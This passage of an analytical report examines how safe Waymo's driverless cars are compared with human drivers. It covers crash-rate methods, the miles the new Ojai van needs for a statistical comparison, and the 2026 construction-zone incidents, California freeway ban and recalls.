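| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
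| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires. It includes any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, no matter who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, because police statistics do not count human-driven cars in those situations either.

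Waymo estimates crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and traffic data in the same counties. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since crash rates vary considerably within a city. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars involves two drivers, each with their own mileage. It also raises the human injury rate to account for NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

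The number of crashes can be calculated from the published results. Waymo puts the reduction at 82.12%, or 841 crashes, so human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes (841 ÷ 0.8212), and Waymo had about 183. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction is 95%, or 55 crashes, so human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had three.

The adjustment for unreported crashes makes a large difference. Without it, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%, or 513 crashes. Some adjustment is reasonable, but Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit its cities. Waymo therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the data "unequivocal" and says that "at least 841 people" avoided injury.

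San Francisco also strongly influences the total because its benchmark is so high. It accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. The reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles are smaller but still large.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has tested the comparison with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the reports on self-driving cars and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They found 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes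 was 81% lower.

The 81% reduction is close to Waymo's 82%, although the underlying rates differ widely. Teoh and colleagues put the injury rate per million miles at 1.49 for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo, while Waymo's figures are 3.77 and 0.67. Because the two methods produce such different rates but nearly the same reduction, the result is unlikely to come from one odd assumption. Both methods still depend on mileage that Waymo publishes and crash reports that Waymo files.

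The study's results for smaller groups are less clear. In San Francisco the reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35%. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only three crashes. That is too few to contradict the 86% reduction in cyclist injury crashes that Waymo reports from its larger record.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that an empty car has no occupants to injure. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle fell by 82% too. This is a good reply, and since the airbag comparison also needs no adjustment for unreported crashes, it is probably Waymo's best single figure.

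### What the comparison leaves out

Analysts also object that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Comparing its cars with human drivers in the same counties and on the same types of road answers much of this objection, but the result cannot be used to predict how the cars would do elsewhere. Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall, so they provide little evidence of how safely an Ojai would drive in a Denver winter.

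The average human driver is not a demanding standard, since the benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is sensible for judging whether Waymo reduces injuries on today's roads, but it can't show whether a Waymo avoids every crash that a sober, attentive driver would.

Safety advocates quoted in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) call the data incomplete. Crash rates do miss some kinds of harm. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, the delay might kill someone, but it would not appear in a comparison of collisions.

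The extra miles Waymo's cars drive without riders could also offset some of the benefit. If the cars were empty for nearly half their miles everywhere, as they are in California, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a rider. That is still about two-thirds below the human benchmark, even though the benchmark isn't adjusted for the miles human taxi drivers drive without passengers.

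### Where the Ojai's miles are

Waymo's 271 million miles almost certainly include some from the Ojai. Waymo counts all miles without a human driver in the five areas, and the van's first employee and public rides were in three of them. But Waymo combines the miles from every version of its hardware and software and publishes no separate rate for the Ojai.

The van's share of the record must be tiny. Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, reports that the total had reached 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so at least 63% of the record predates the first driverless Ojai rides. Waymo had reached 220.6 million miles by the end of March and added nearly 51 million in the next three months, or close to 150 miles a day per car. At that rate, 100 Ojais running from 12 February to the end of June would have driven about 2.1 million miles, less than 1% of the total.

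The combined figure could therefore hide a serious problem with the Ojai. By June, the vans would have had about eight injury crashes at the rate of human drivers, or one or two at the rate of the rest of Waymo's fleet. Those six or seven extra crashes would lower Waymo's overall reduction by about half a percentage point. The unchanged reduction, which was also 82% in March (Waymo, 2026), is therefore no evidence about the van's safety.

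Waymo says it combines the data because dividing them into small groups makes it harder to tell a real difference from chance. It notes that researchers often combine data on several carmakers' versions of automatic emergency braking in the same way. This is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's fleet as a whole has been safer than human drivers, but someone deciding whether to get into an Ojai needs to know how safe that particular vehicle is.

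Waymo relies on a safety case for new hardware and software. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system is safe enough to release. Waymo has published its release criteria but apparently not the sixth generation's results against them.

Outsiders can at least identify the Ojai's crashes, because the reports to NHTSA name the vehicle and the generation of its driving system. Platform Aeronaut's copy of one report, *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes a June crash in which a pickup truck ran a stop sign and hit a driverless Ojai that was slowing to 5 miles an hour near a Los Angeles junction. Nobody reported an injury. Another report copied by Platform Aeronaut describes a March collision between a heavy truck and a driverless Ojai that had already stopped, also with no reported injuries.

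The reports also include a crash that the driverless record leaves out. In May, an Ojai was slowing for a queue in Los Angeles when its test driver took over, tried to pass on the right, and hit a pickup and a street light pole. According to Platform Aeronaut, the driver went to hospital with moderate injuries. The crash probably shouldn't count against the driverless system, since a person was steering. Even a complete list of the Ojais' crashes would not give a crash rate without the number of driverless miles they have covered.

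### How many miles the Ojai needs

The number of miles needed depends on the claim being tested. An Ojai fleet that drove about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, that its injury-crash rate was lower than the human rate of 3.77 per million miles. This assumes that injury crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per million miles. The chance of having none in *m* million miles is then e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. At the human rate, *m* is 3 ÷ 3.77, or about 0.8.

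Even if the Ojai is just as safe as the rest of Waymo's fleet, it has about a four in ten chance of failing that test by having at least one injury crash in 0.8 million miles. With one crash, the same confidence would require about 1.3 million miles in total.

Comparing the Ojai with the Jaguar is much harder, because both probably crash rarely. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is close enough to the fifth generation's to use in its place. In ten million miles, an Ojai as safe as the Jaguar would have about seven injury crashes, while one twice as dangerous would have 13 or 14. Seven or fewer would make the higher rate unlikely.

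| Question about the Ojai | Rate to rule out, per million miles | Crashes observed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers? | 3.77 | 0 | 0.8 million |
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers? | 3.77 | 1 | 1.3 million |
| Less than twice the Jaguar's injury rate? | 1.35 | 7 | 9.7 million |
| Fewer serious crashes than human drivers? | 0.21 | 0 | 14 million |
| Less than twice the Jaguar's serious-crash rate? | 0.022 | 7 | 590 million |

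Ten million miles is close to the minimum for comparing the Ojai with the Jaguar. Over that distance, an equally safe Ojai would have eight or more injury crashes more than a third of the time by chance, and the result would be inconclusive. With a little over 15 million miles, the chance of a clear result rises above 80%.

Comparing rates of serious crashes takes far more miles because these crashes are so rare. Waymo had about three in 271 million miles, so ruling out a rate twice as high would take more than double the distance the fleet has driven. Three crashes are also a weak baseline, because that count is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about one to nine over the same distance.

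Deaths are rarer still. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had half as many, the difference could be due to chance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

By early December the Ojais may have driven enough to allow a first comparison of injury crashes. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles and an earlier one covered 3,871 Jaguars, which suggests there are about 600 Ojais. Electrek's count of Jaguars implies 800. If the fleet grew steadily from 100 in May to between 600 and 800, and each van drove 150 miles a day, the total would be about 12 to 14 million miles. Waymo could publish the comparison without revealing much about its business beyond the vans' mileage.

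Even then, Waymo would have to compare the Ojai with the Jaguar in the same places, because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Some of the miles would also come from software that Waymo had already replaced, since NHTSA's crash reports list Version 10 of the sixth generation in March and Version 11 by May.

### Into the construction zones

Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes in 2026. On 11 April, one Waymo in Phoenix passed a ramp closure sign and entered a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

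NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, attributes the problem to software that did not recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 fifth-generation systems.

The recall included no Ojais. According to NHTSA, the systems outside the recall were not capable of driverless freeway operation, so the sixth generation presumably could not yet have made the same error with nobody at the wheel. Its absence from the recall is therefore not evidence that it handled construction zones better.

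Waymo's new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned roadworks and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the affected cars by 29 June.

The cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and Wilkins reports that they involved both generations. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three Waymos entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

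Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) says three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, while the recall filing says 9 November. The difference matters because the update was not yet out on 5 November. The filing's date is probably right, as it fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), which on 17 November placed the incident in the previous week.

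### California's ban and the November recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Besides the construction zones, it cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them, when a Waymo tried to pass them. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

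The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because, KQED reports, the cars had kept entering active construction zones even after the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order changed Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Presumably, Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

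The ban became public on 17 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo had by then also suspended freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". Aguilar Prieto reports that, outside California, the suspension affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued.

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. Rivers reports that each appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the driverless fleet.

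| Recall | Problem | Systems covered | Remedy by 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, 26E035 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | 3,871, fifth generation | Software update in June, but similar incidents followed |
| November 2026, 26E086 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive | 4,488, both generations | No permanent fix, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways |
| November 2026, traffic control | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488, both generations | Software update completed on 6 November |

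The traffic-control recall followed a collision at a junction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) carries a Reuters report that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. The car may have set off when it lost sight of the signal to stop. Keeping the cars off freeways would not have solved this problem, because it can arise on any street.

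There is no sign that Waymo had returned to freeways by early December, in California or anywhere else.

### Skill and faults carry over together

The Ojai appears to have inherited the fifth generation's trouble with closed lanes, since the November recall covers both. The May flood recall also covers both. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car could detect a flooded lane and still not stop.

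If shared software explains these faults, the Ojai should also have much of the Jaguar's skill. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Obeying red lights and speed limits presumably explains a good part of that difference, and the Ojai should do both just as well.

Other parts of the record depend more on the hardware. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. Avoiding those crashes depended on detecting pedestrians, which the Ojai does with different sensors. The effect of a crash on passengers depends on Zeekr's seats, airbags and bodywork, and a good record in a Jaguar is little evidence about those.

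Front-to-rear crashes are Waymo's most common kind of injury crash, accounting for 88 of the 183. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes of this kind, the other vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice. The new sensors have only limited ability to prevent crashes caused by inattentive drivers behind the car, so the Ojai may well have a similar rate of front-to-rear crashes.

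Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon told Streetsblog NYC (2026), "When you make a big change to software, you might find new problems." The Ojai has new hardware as well. Its safety could therefore be worse than the Jaguar's in ways that the old record doesn't show, or better if the new sensors work as Waymo says.

### Do the recalls show that the process works?

In a statement to Gizmodo quoted by Wilkins, Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving environments. This view is defensible. In May, Waymo's safety staff restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the construction zone, before anyone had reported a crash. Waymo installed the June update in only 13 days because it owns every car, whereas an ordinary carmaker has to persuade thousands of owners to accept a repair.

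Recalls alone are also a poor measure of danger, because a company that looks hard for faults will find more of them. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, though nobody counts how often. Waymo emphasises that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Eleven incidents without a collision are only weak evidence of safety. Even if the incidents were independent, they would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about one in four. Incidents in which cars followed one another through the same gap in the cones are not independent, so the evidence is weaker still. Some of the closed lanes had workers in them, and a single collision at freeway speed could have killed someone.

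The case against Waymo rests mainly on problems that continued after its fixes. California acted because cars kept entering construction zones after the June update. NHTSA has similar doubts about the December 2025 recall of cars that stopped for school buses but set off again too soon. In November it opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. A Waymo also drove into a flooded road in Atlanta a month after the temporary fix for flooding.

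The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents without preventing them all. If Waymo's cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn as in the spring, a similar number of incidents would mean the rate had halved. Waymo has not published the mileage. But it had told NHTSA in July that the remedy was in place. After eight more incidents, it was still running driverless cars on freeways in November, and in California the regulator stopped the service before Waymo did.

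IIHS president David Harkey supports the finding that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but he warns in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues recommend making companies report their mileage by month, location and whether anyone was supervising the car. NHTSA's crash reports already include the generation of the driving system. If NHTSA required mileage reports to include it too, outsiders could calculate the Ojai's crash rate.
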